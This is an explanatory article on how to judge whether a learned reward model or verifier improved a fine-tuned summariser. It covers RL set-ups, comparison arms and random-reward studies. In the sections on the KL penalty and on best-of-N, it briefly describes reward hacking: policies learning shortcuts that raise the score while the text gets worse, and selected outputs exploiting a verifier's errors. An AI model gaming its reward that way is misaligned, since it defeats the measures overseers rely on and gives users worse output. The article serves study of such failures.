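# Judging whether a learned verifier or reward model improved a fine-tuned language model when automatic metrics barely move

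## The question and the terms it needs

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes several outputs, each receives a numerical score, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics or code, a short program can often supply the score. For summaries or stories, no such program usually exists, so developers train a second model to score them. This second model takes human labour to build and computing power to run, so it is fair to ask whether it improved the language model. This is hardest to judge when the usual automatic measures of text quality barely change.

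A team has a model that summarises news articles. The team asks people which of two summaries is better, trains a scoring model on their answers, and uses reinforcement learning to train the summariser to get higher scores from that model. The summariser's ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries on a scale from 0 to 100, rises from 28.4 to 28.7. The team now has to decide whether to drop the scoring model or maintain it through every new version of the summariser. The 0.3-point gain might be noise, or it might reflect a larger improvement that word overlap mostly misses.

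The team and its figures are invented, but the set-up is standard. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built such a summariser at OpenAI for Reddit posts, and their procedure contains most of the parts that need names.

### The models involved

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A model with only this training continues the text it is given and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has only been pretrained, produces the name George W. Bush and then continues with an executive order, a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, produces only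 the name and the dates of his two terms.

The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to assign higher likelihood to example answers. Stiennon and colleagues used a filtered set of 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary written by its poster. They note that the SFT objective does not distinguish important errors from trivial ones, so it may penalize a made-up fact no more than a harmless synonym. Reinforcement learning (RL) against a score for the whole summary is one way to address this.

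In a test of a reward stage, it is useful to define the "base model" as the model just before that stage, although many writers reserve the term for a model with pretraining only. For the summariser, the base model has had both pretraining and SFT. Once RL starts to change that model, it is called the policy.

A reward model gives a text a quality score, which RL then raises. Stiennon and colleagues made theirs out of the SFT summariser by adding a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it on pairs of summaries of the same post, each pair with a human verdict. Turning verdicts on pairs into scores for single texts takes a little statistics. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and puts the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i + p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r_i}$, where the score $r_i$ can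 be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

This is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, applied to the gap between the two scores.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable. For a prompt $x$, a preferred text $y_c$ and a rejected text $y_r$, that means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big).$$

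If both texts get the same score, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred text scores one point higher, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and training raises its score relative to the other text's.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading the absolute value of such a reward as a probability. Stiennon and colleagues had to choose a zero point themselves, and shifted the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged 0. If the team's mean reward climbs from 1.2 to 2.0 during training, it can therefore conclude that the optimisation worked, but not that a reader would call the summaries good.

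A verifier judges whether an output is acceptable. A programmatic verifier is fixed code, such as a program that returns 1 if the final answer to a maths problem matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. A learned verifier is a trained model. To train a common type, which Lambert calls an "outcome reward model", developers label sampled solutions as correct ($c = 1$) or incorrect ($c = 0$) and train the verifier to output a probability $p$ of correctness, with the loss $-[c \log p + (1 - c)\log(1 - p)]$. An output of 0.9 from such a verifier is an estimated 90% chance that the solution is correct, whereas a score of 0.9 from a Bradley–Terry reward model can be interpreted only relative to another score.

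Verifiers and reward models overlap in practice, and "reward module" can refer to either when the difference does not matter. Some teams do not train a reward module at all. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) had no preference data for their Norwegian chat model, so they prompted an existing language model to grade each response and used the grades as the reward. A reward module can also improve outputs without changing the language model. In best-of-N, one samples N outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

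### How a score changes the policy

A raw score is a poor guide to training, because some prompts are easier than others. RL works better with the advantage, which is how much an output beats what the policy normally achieves on the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), that trains a further network to estimate this norm. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no such network. It samples a group of outputs for one prompt, scores them all, and computes the advantage of output $i$ from the group itself:

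$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Training then makes tokens in outputs with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in outputs with a negative advantage less likely, while limiting the size of each step.

Suppose the summariser writes four summaries of one article and the reward model scores them 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7. The mean is 1.0. The average squared distance from the mean is 0.25, so the standard deviation is 0.5.

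| Summary | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1.4 |
| B | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | 1.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| D | 1.7 | +0.7 | +1.4 |

The policy becomes more likely to write something like D and less likely to write something like A, while B and C have little influence.

If the gaps were a hundred times smaller, with scores of 0.993, 0.999, 1.001 and 1.007, the standard deviation would shrink to 0.005 and the advantages would be the same as in the table. Four summaries with nearly equal scores would therefore change the policy as much as four with clearly different scores. This is a concern with a learned scorer, because gaps that small may be nothing but error. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) tested four leading reward models on prompts with more than one good answer and found them oversensitive, meaning that they give different scores to answers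 of equal quality. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that omits dividing by the standard deviation. Near-ties then have almost no effect, but hard prompts on which only a few attempts succeed also get less weight, and those may be well worth learning from.

If all four summaries score 1.0, every numerator and the standard deviation are zero, so the formula is undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting all the advantages to 0. Other code adds a tiny constant to the denominator, with the same result. The group then provides no learning signal from the reward, whether the four outputs are equally good or equally bad. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls prompts where this happens "zero-variance prompts".

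Exact ties are unusual for a reward model with continuous scores but common for a verifier that returns only pass or fail. If the SFT model already passes on 95% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, a group of four comes out all-pass or all-fail about 81% of the time, and those groups give the policy no training signal. With 64 samples per question, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the share drops to about 4%. A team whose metrics hardly moved would benefit from checking what fraction of its training prompts had any spread in their scores, which *SCOPE-RL* defines formally. If the fraction was small, the verifier had little chance to change the model, however accurate its judgements were.

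The remaining part of the method is a brake. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the SFT model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy writes $y$ in response to $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model. Stiennon and colleagues took the penalty straight out of the reward:

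$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}.$$

If the policy has become ten times as likely as the SFT model to write a summary, the logarithm of that ratio is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers the summary's reward by 0.23 points. GRPO normally puts the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, so that it does not affect the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* set the coefficient to 0.04.

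Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep the summaries similar to the text the reward model was trained on. Without it, a large policy can quickly learn shortcuts that raise the score while the text gets worse, which researchers call reward hacking. But a high $\beta$ holds the policy close to the base model, so every metric also stays close to the base model's value. In a zero-variance group under GRPO, the penalty is the only term left, so the update can only pull the policy back towards the reference. A flat ROUGE score may therefore reflect the training settings more than the quality of the reward model.

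### What the metrics compute

An automatic metric is a computed score for text. Most common ones count the n-grams (runs of n words or characters) that an output shares with a human-written reference.

BLEU, a machine translation metric, measures the share of the output's n-grams (sequences of one to four words) that also appear in the reference. It penalises outputs that are too short. ROUGE, a summarisation metric, measures how much of the reference appears in the output. In its single-word version, each word of a 30-word reference is worth 3.3 points, so an average gain of 0.3 points means about one more matching word in every eleven summaries.

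A metric that matches characters penalizes differences in word endings less than one that matches only whole words. *CHRF++* (Popović, 2017) proposed such a metric, chrF++, for translation. It averages over character n-grams up to length six together with single words and word pairs. It combines precision $P$ (the share of the output's n-grams found in the reference) with recall $R$ (the share of the reference's n-grams found in the output) as $(1 + \beta^2)PR/(\beta^2 P + R)$. Setting $\beta$ to 2 gives recall more weight than precision. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.

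Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, trained neural networks on human judgements of translations to predict how people would rate an output, given the source sentence and a reference. COMET is therefore a learned metric with its own training data and errors, which makes it similar to a reward model. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that the two are much the same tool in separate research fields, with reward models used to improve a model and metrics used to monitor it. If the metric and the reward model learned from similar human judgements, they may make the same errors, which would make a rise in one weaker confirmation of a rise in the other.

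None of the four metrics measures fluency or coherence separately. Fluency is how grammatical and natural a text reads, regardless of whether it is true or well organised. Samuel and colleagues also require it to read as if a native speaker had written it. Coherence is how well the sentences connect across a whole text, and cohesion is how well neighbouring sentences connect. Studies use these terms differently. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, asked raters to score "coherence" but defined it as how easy a summary is to read on its own, which also covers much of fluency. Readers therefore need to know what raters were asked in order to interpret either score.

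### Marginal value and the four outcomes

The marginal value of a reward module is a difference between two systems:

$$\text{marginal value} = Q(\text{system with the module}) - Q(\text{best alternative without it}),$$

where $Q$ is the same measure of quality on the same prompts. Suppose the summariser scored 19.0 on ROUGE after pretraining alone. The final model, at 28.7, is then 9.7 points better than where it began, but SFT supplied 9.4 of those points, and at most 0.3 are left for the reward model. Even 0.3 may be too generous, because the best alternative need not be the SFT model as it stood: more example summaries might have bought the same gain.

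Headroom, the improvement still possible on a task from a given starting model, also limits the marginal value. If the SFT summaries already read as smoothly as professional prose, no reward model can add much fluency, so one should expect a flat result on fluency.

$Q$ can be a metric or the judgement of readers, and the two can part ways. That leaves the team with four possible situations.

| | Readers notice an improvement | Readers notice no improvement |
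|---|---|---|
| Metric rises | The module probably helped. The open question is whether something cheaper would have helped as much. | The policy moved towards what the metric counts, and readers gain nothing from it. The case for keeping the module is weak. |
| Metric stays flat | The improvement lies in something the metric does not count. The module may be worth keeping on the readers' evidence alone. | There was no headroom, or too little signal reached the policy, or the module scores text badly. The team should drop it unless it can find and fix the cause. |

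A gain of 0.3 can come from chance, so it doesn't show which row of this table the summariser belongs in. The right-hand column is also ambiguous. Readers who notice no improvement may prefer the old summaries, which is a stronger reason to drop the module than indifference. Or the team may have asked too few readers to detect a real improvement. A study's chance of detecting a real difference of a given size is called its statistical power, and a small study can have too little of it.

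## Choosing what to compare the module with

Even if the summariser is better after RL than before it, the reward model may have contributed nothing, because the RL stage changed several things at once. The policy had more training, on more articles, and it learned from its own summaries instead of human ones. RL also tends to concentrate probability on outputs the model already favoured, which alone can raise a score. To credit the reward model, the team has to rule out these causes by testing other versions of the system (each version is called an arm).

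| Arm to compare with the module's run | What a gap between the two shows |
|---|---|
| The base model, untouched | The RL stage as a whole had an effect |
| More SFT on the same data | RL did something that further examples would not have done |
| The same RL run with a plain metric as the reward | The module adds something to a cheap formula |
| The same RL run with random or shuffled rewards | The content of the rewards mattered |

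Every arm also needs the same test prompts and decoding settings (the rules for drawing text from the model). Comparing with the base model is the most common choice, but it rules out the fewest alternative explanations.

### More supervised fine-tuning on the same data

The team paid people to say which of two summaries was better. The preferred summary in each pair can also be used as a training example, so in a fair SFT arm the team would continue training the SFT summariser on the preferred summaries. If that arm also reaches 28.7 on ROUGE, the human judgements may have been worth buying, but the team has no evidence that it needed a reward model to use them.

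Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tried to measure only what RL adds after SFT. They generated 1,877 tasks about diagnosing failed AI training jobs. Each task shows a faulty configuration with log excerpts, and the model has to name the fault, compute certain quantities and correct the settings. A fixed program checks each part separately and awards a score between 0 and 1. They used 1,200 tasks for training, 236 as an ordinary test set, 200 as a hard test set and 241 to test performance under distribution shift, with wording and task variants that the model had not seen.

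In a pilot, they started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model already tuned to follow instructions. Fifteen steps of GRPO moved its score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.314, while one pass of SFT over the correct answers raised it to 0.785. They therefore wrote down a new question before the main run: what does RL add after SFT?

They also fixed the main comparisons, the statistical test and the wording of the conclusions in advance. They would report a null result as no detectable gain at this scale of training, and an effect of less than about one point as "modest but measurable" if its confidence interval excluded zero. They reserved strong language for effects of five points or more. They gave the ordinary test set no weight in the conclusions because the pilot had already used it. Nobody had run a model on the shifted tasks before the main run.

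| Arm | Hard tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| SFT | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| SFT, then 60 steps of GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| 60 steps of GRPO without SFT | 0.325 | 0.370 |

Someone who saw only the first and third rows could report that a model trained with a verifier had improved its score by about 0.52. On the shifted tasks, SFT accounted for 0.515 of the 0.518 gain.

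The preregistered tests covered tasks that require a computed quantity and tasks in which two faults interact. On the hard set, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to +0.51. On the shifted set it added 0.33 points, with an interval from +0.02 to +0.68. By the agreed wording, the first result is no detectable gain and the second is a modest but measurable one. The second result is still fragile, because Sagtani and Garg computed the intervals by resampling tasks, which does not account for variation between training runs. They also ran two main tests, and widening the intervals to allow for that would probably take the lower end of the second one below zero.

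#### Headroom accounting

A gain this small could mean that SFT had left nothing to improve, or that RL failed to improve what was left. To separate these, Sagtani and Garg calculated the headroom that each model leaves:

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (1 - s_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score on task $i$ and 1 is the highest possible score.

| | Hard tasks | Shifted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Headroom of the starting model | 69.1 points | 66.0 points |
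| Gained by SFT | 51.9 (75%) | 51.5 (78%) |
| Headroom left after SFT | 17.2 | 14.5 |
| Gained by GRPO after SFT | 0.22 (about 1% of what was left) | 0.33 (about 2%) |

So there was room for improvement, but GRPO achieved almost none of it. The run without SFT had about four times as much room to improve and gained only 1.6 and 3.0 points.

The same calculation is harder for summaries, because no summary scores 100 on ROUGE against someone else's reference. One rough substitute for a ceiling of 100 is the score a second human summary gets against the first. If that score is 31, a summariser at 28.4 has 2.6 points of headroom, and a gain of 0.3 is about 12% of it. This ceiling applies only to what ROUGE measures, and readers may see much more room for improvement.

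#### Errors that repeat

Sagtani and Garg then asked why GRPO had used so little of the headroom. They drew three answers per task from the SFT model and looked at the tasks it had not fully solved. All three answers got the same score on 95 of 160 such tasks in the hard set and 89 of 163 in the shifted set. In most of these ties, the model missed the same item in the same way each time. Ties give GRPO no learning signal, which may be why the trained policy's score differed from the SFT model's on only 17 of the 200 hard tasks and 24 of the 241 shifted ones.

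They present this as a hypothesis, and their evidence for it has a gap. They measured agreement among three answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random the sampling is), but training used groups of eight at 0.9, where complete ties should be rarer. If the hypothesis is right, RL will add more on tasks where the SFT model's errors vary from one sample to the next. A team can check for this variation before training by sampling several outputs per prompt and counting how often one is clearly better than the others.

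#### What the result covers

The study used one small model, one RL algorithm, one training seed and a short run at a low learning rate. The SFT examples were the task generator's own correct answers, which favours SFT because demonstrations are rarely that good. Most importantly, the verifier was a program that made no errors of judgement. The study is therefore a good example of how to measure marginal value, but it gives little guidance on how much a learned verifier would improve prose quality. Computing for the whole study cost $8.69, so the method is affordable, at least for small models.

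### A plain metric as the reward

A learned reward model has to justify its extra compute against simpler rewards as well as against SFT. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran nearly all the arms needed for this comparison in *BLEUBERI*. They trained three language models on 5,000 instructions from a pool of mostly writing tasks. The two Qwen models had only been pretrained, while the Llama model had already had a round of SFT. One arm used SFT. The others used GRPO, with rewards from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, BLEU against reference answers, or a random number between 0 and 1. The scores below are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks.

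| Arm | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| RL, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| RL, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| RL, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| *Reward model minus base* | *+11.6* | *+6.1* | *+2.5* |
| *Reward model minus best alternative* | *+1.3* | *+2.4* | *−1.6* |

The reward model looks worthwhile in all three cases if the arm that used it is compared only with the base model. Its advantage over the best arm without it is small on the Qwen models and negative on Llama, where SFT did best. The averages have no confidence intervals, so a gap of 1.3 points may be noise.

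BLEU worked well as a reward because, on this kind of task, it matches human preferences almost as often as the reward model does. On about 900 pairs of chatbot answers, Chang and colleagues found that BLEU with five references scored the answer users preferred higher 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the reward model and 65.1% for choosing the longer answer. Human raters who compared the trained models judged the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained outputs about equal.

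BLEU needs a reference answer for every training prompt, and other language models wrote about half of the references in this study, so the BLEU arm still depends on compute-heavy models even though BLEU itself takes little compute. Chang and colleagues also chose training instructions on which the base model had low BLEU scores, which could have favoured the BLEU arm. To check, they retrained the reward-model arm on instructions with low reward-model scores and got similar results. They concede that SFT and GRPO work so differently that no comparison between them is completely fair.

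The summarisation team computes ROUGE, so it already has reference summaries and can train an arm on ROUGE directly. It should not then judge that arm by ROUGE, because a policy trained to raise a metric will usually raise it whether or not the text improves. It would be fairer to compare the runs using readers' judgments or a metric that neither run was trained on.

### Random and shuffled rewards

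A random-reward arm repeats the RL run with a reward that carries no information. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) explored an early version of this idea in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English translation model with BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73, about the size of the gain the summarisation team is trying to explain. The model's next-word predictions also became more concentrated, with their average entropy (a measure of how widely probability is spread over the options) falling from 3.45 to 2.82. In simulations, predictions became more concentrated even when every word earned the same reward. Choshen and colleagues concluded that some reported gains from RL may come from this effect rather than from information in the reward.

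*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes this. With a constant reward, translation got worse at the usual learning rate and improved by only 0.09 BLEU on average at a tenth of that rate. Informative rewards added at most 0.5 BLEU on the kind of text the model was already trained on, but up to 6.7 BLEU when it had to adapt to a new kind.

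A constant reward gives GRPO no training signal, so its control needs scores that vary but carry no information. The team could flip a coin for each output, but shuffling the module's own scores within each group is a closer match. For the four summaries scored earlier, the team would assign the scores 0.3, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.7 at random. The advantages would still be −1.4, −0.2, +0.2 and +1.4, so the training signal would be as strong as before and would lose only its link to quality.

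#### When random rewards raise scores

An arm trained on random rewards can improve, even though pushes in random directions should cancel out. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, and coin-flip rewards added 21.4. Rewarding answers that matched a *wrong* solution added 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the requested box, right or wrong, added 13.8.

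The effect depends heavily on the model and the test. Shao and colleagues found that such rewards usually helped Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models little or made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition whose problems are newer than the models' training data, the substitutes for correct answers changed Qwen's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to Qwen2.5-Math's tendency, already present before RL, to write Python code as part of its reasoning. The model can't run the code, but its answers are more accurate when they include it. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 95% during training with random rewards. Making the original model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without further training.

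Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards could favour one behaviour by pointing to clipping, which GRPO uses to limit each step. Once a token's probability has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, good rewards stop pushing it up, and once it has fallen by that much, bad rewards stop pushing it down. Random rewards can therefore only lower a probability that is above the upper limit and only raise one that is below the lower limit. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so on balance clipping can only raise it. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and can reach either. As a result, the model drifts towards whatever it already tended to write.

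When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, accuracy no longer rose reliably, although it still rose by chance in some runs. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite. Accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it. They also found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in this model, which they calculate is too few to guide learning.

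Wu and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark released later, the rate was 0% for both models. Wu and colleagues then generated fresh arithmetic problems, on which only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. Both they and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) propose that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers.

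Contamination probably explains much of the MATH-500 result, but other experiments show gains without it. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic arithmetic problems and two versions of OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after the developers had begun training it on more carefully chosen data. Both versions trained on identical responses with identical random rewards. When the responses came from the later version, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. So the state of the model matters, apart from the quality of the responses it learns from.

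Chen and colleagues similarly argue that random rewards help strong models but not weak ones, and they report gains for a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. They theorize that random rewards do less damage when most responses are already correct. This seems a better explanation of why a strong model is not harmed than of why it improves. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also emphasizes models' existing skill and identifies tasks on which they do well with no sign of contamination.

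The effect of random rewards also depends on the algorithm and can vary widely between runs, so a single random-reward run can mislead in either direction. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that performance stayed flat under random rewards with RLOO and REBEL, two RL methods without clipping, as theory predicts. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. Mao and colleagues saw the same instability on a larger scale. In one of their conditions, the average gain was 4.5 points, but the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%.

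*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this literature, treats the cause as unsettled because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. A team can still use the control, because if the shuffled run improves as much as the real one, the gain did not come from the reward module's judgements. For ordinary text, the results of Chang and colleagues suggest smaller effects than in mathematics. Random rewards raised the 7B Qwen model's score by 1.0 point and lowered the 3B model's by 4.3. On the 3B model, the reward model beat the random-reward run by 10.4 points but beat SFT by only 4.0, so a random-reward run can be a very weak baseline.

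### The same decoding settings in every arm

Some of the gains in these experiments may come from measuring the untouched model badly. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven well-known RL papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and compared their reported pre-RL scores with official or standardised results. In most of the papers, the pre-RL scores were much too low. In quite a few cases, the model did worse after RL than it had before RL under a proper test. They suspect the papers used the wrong temperature, set too low a limit on output length, extracted the final answer poorly, or left worked examples out of the prompt.

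Wu and colleagues found that adding the official chat template, the fixed markers that divide a conversation into turns, sharply lowered the MATH-500 accuracy of the pretrained Qwen models. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought the model back to the accuracy it had without the template. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a blog summary of the debate, subtracts about 15 points as a rough correction, which leaves a gain of around 5 points from random rewards and around 15 from correct ones. That correction is a guess, but it widens the relative gap between correct and random rewards. Standardised testing may also change which method looks best. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that gains from SFT held up across benchmarks.

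For summaries, the likely problems are a length limit that cuts off the base model's longer outputs and a prompt format that only the RL policy was trained on. Temperature needs particular care because RL often makes a policy more certain, much as lowering the temperature does for a model without RL. If the team samples every arm at a temperature of 1, the RL policy may look better only because it picks fewer unlikely tokens. Identical settings are therefore the minimum. It is safer to try two or three temperatures for each arm on a separate set of articles, then run the final test with the best one for each.

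### The smallest useful set of arms

The team already has two of the models it needs to compare, the SFT summariser and the policy trained with the reward model. It should test both again with the same prompts, length limit and choice of temperatures. This takes no training. If the 0.3-point gain disappears, the team can stop looking for its cause in the reward model.

The next comparison to add is further SFT on the preferred summaries, which usually takes much less compute than an RL run. RL added little or nothing beyond what SFT achieved in Sagtani and Garg's experiments and in Chang and colleagues' experiments on Llama.

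If the team can do only one more RL run and has references, it should use ROUGE as the reward. That run shares most of the side effects of RL because it uses the same procedure, and it also tests whether a formula that needs no training can replace the reward model. Without references, the team should do the shuffled-reward run. A team that has time and compute for both should do both, because training on ROUGE can damage the text and make the reward model look good by contrast. Another option is best-of-N with the SFT model, which needs the reward model but no training run.

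These four arms are enough for a first decision if the control run starts from the same SFT model as the reward model's run and uses the same prompts, number of steps and KL penalty. Its learning rate may need to be lower. The constant-reward translation runs got worse at the standard rate and recovered at a lower one, so if the control run deteriorates, the team should repeat it at a lower rate before attributing the gap to the reward model.

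## Testing the verifier by letting it select outputs

Before starting an RL run, the team can check whether its reward model gives better summaries higher scores. It samples 16 summaries of each test article from the SFT summariser, scores them with the reward model and keeps the top one (best-of-N with N = 16). If readers see no difference between these summaries and ones picked at random, RL with this reward model is unlikely to help much, because it starts from the same scores on the same kind of text.

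The random picks should come from the same 16 samples, so that the reward model's choice is the only difference. The team should also compare the selected summaries with the SFT model's output at its best temperature. Best-of-N needs a temperature above zero, since otherwise all 16 samples would be identical, but Stiennon and colleagues found that their summarisers did best at zero. Selection therefore has to make up for the quality lost by sampling at a higher temperature before it can show a gain. Picking the longest of the 16 is a useful third comparison, because the reward model may favour length. When people improved a summary by shortening it, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human judges.

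The SFT model wrote every selected summary unaided, so selection avoids the loss of fluency that can occur when a verifier steers the model word by word.

### How far selection moves the outputs

Best-of-N changes the distribution of outputs, so it has a KL divergence from the base model just as a trained policy does. The usual estimate is

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which gives 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.84 nats for N = 16 (the nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Many papers treat this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when the model is very unlikely to write the same text twice in N samples, as with paragraph-length summaries. It can be far off when outputs repeat. In their example, a model has two equally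 likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most make the better one certain, which is a divergence of 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N rises.

Beirami and colleagues also proved that the output selected from N samples outscores a fresh output from the base model, on the verifier's own scores, at most N/(N+1) of the time. The fresh output is one of N+1 samples from the same model, so it has a 1/(N+1) chance of scoring highest. For N = 16 the limit is 94%. A scorer that assigned random scores would also reach 94%, so a high win rate on the verifier's own scores is no evidence of quality.

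Selection can partly substitute for RL. Stiennon and colleagues found that human labellers judged best-of-N and PPO summaries to be of similar quality when their average reward was the same, although the PPO policy had moved further from the SFT model in KL divergence. A team comparing the two methods should therefore match them on reward, not KL.

This test only covers rewards that selection can reach. Even choosing the best of N = 2,048 outputs gives a KL divergence of at most 6.6 nats from the original model, while Stiennon and colleagues trained one PPO policy to a divergence of about 250. A reward model that does well at N = 16 can still lead to reward hacking later in training.

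### The expected gain from selection

A simple model shows what the gain depends on. For one prompt, suppose that an output's true quality and its verifier score follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and that quality has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_q$. Outputs that score $z$ standard deviations above the prompt's average then have an average quality of $\mu + \rho\,\sigma_q z$. Best-of-N keeps the output with the largest $z$. If $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal values, then

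$$\text{expected gain} = \rho \, \sigma_q \, m_N.$$

The last factor is about 1.03 for N = 4, 1.77 for N = 16, 2.34 for N = 64 and 3.4 for N = 2,048. Going from 16 samples to 2,048 takes 128 times as much compute and does not quite double the gain.

The other two factors can each remove the gain. In the table below, quality is an average reader rating on a 7-point scale.

| | $\rho$ | $\sigma_q$ | Gain at N = 16 | Gain at N = 16 with a perfect verifier |
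|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful verifier, varied summaries | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 1.42 |
| Weak verifier, varied summaries | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.07 | 1.42 |
| Useful verifier, near-equal summaries | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A gain of 0.07 points is too small for most rating studies to detect. With the weak verifier, a better reward model could gain up to 1.42 points. With summaries of nearly equal quality, no reward model could gain more than 0.14, so the team should stop working on the reward model and try to change what the summariser produces.

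The team can tell these cases apart by having people select summaries too. One group of readers picks the best of four summaries for each article. Because those picks will partly reflect chance, a second group compares them with random ones. If the second group prefers the human picks to random ones but doesn't prefer the reward model's picks, the reward model is weak. If it prefers neither, the summaries are probably about equally good.

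Both $\rho$ and $\sigma_q$ describe outputs for a single prompt. A reward model that gives high scores to summaries of simple articles and low scores to summaries of complicated ones may correlate well with quality over the whole test set and still be useless for choosing between two summaries of the same article. Accuracy on pairs avoids this problem if both texts in each pair answer the same prompt. Under the normal model, the verifier ranks a share $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$ of such pairs correctly, which is 66.7% for a correlation of 0.5 and 51.6% for 0.05.

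Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers on 66.5% of pairs of news summaries, and labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. By the formula, the model's agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 with one labeller's verdicts. Its correlation with average opinion is probably higher, since single verdicts are noisy.

### When more selection makes the text worse

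Under the formula, quality keeps rising with N. For real verifiers, the formula becomes inaccurate when N is very large, because the highest-scoring outputs are increasingly ones that exploit the verifier's errors.

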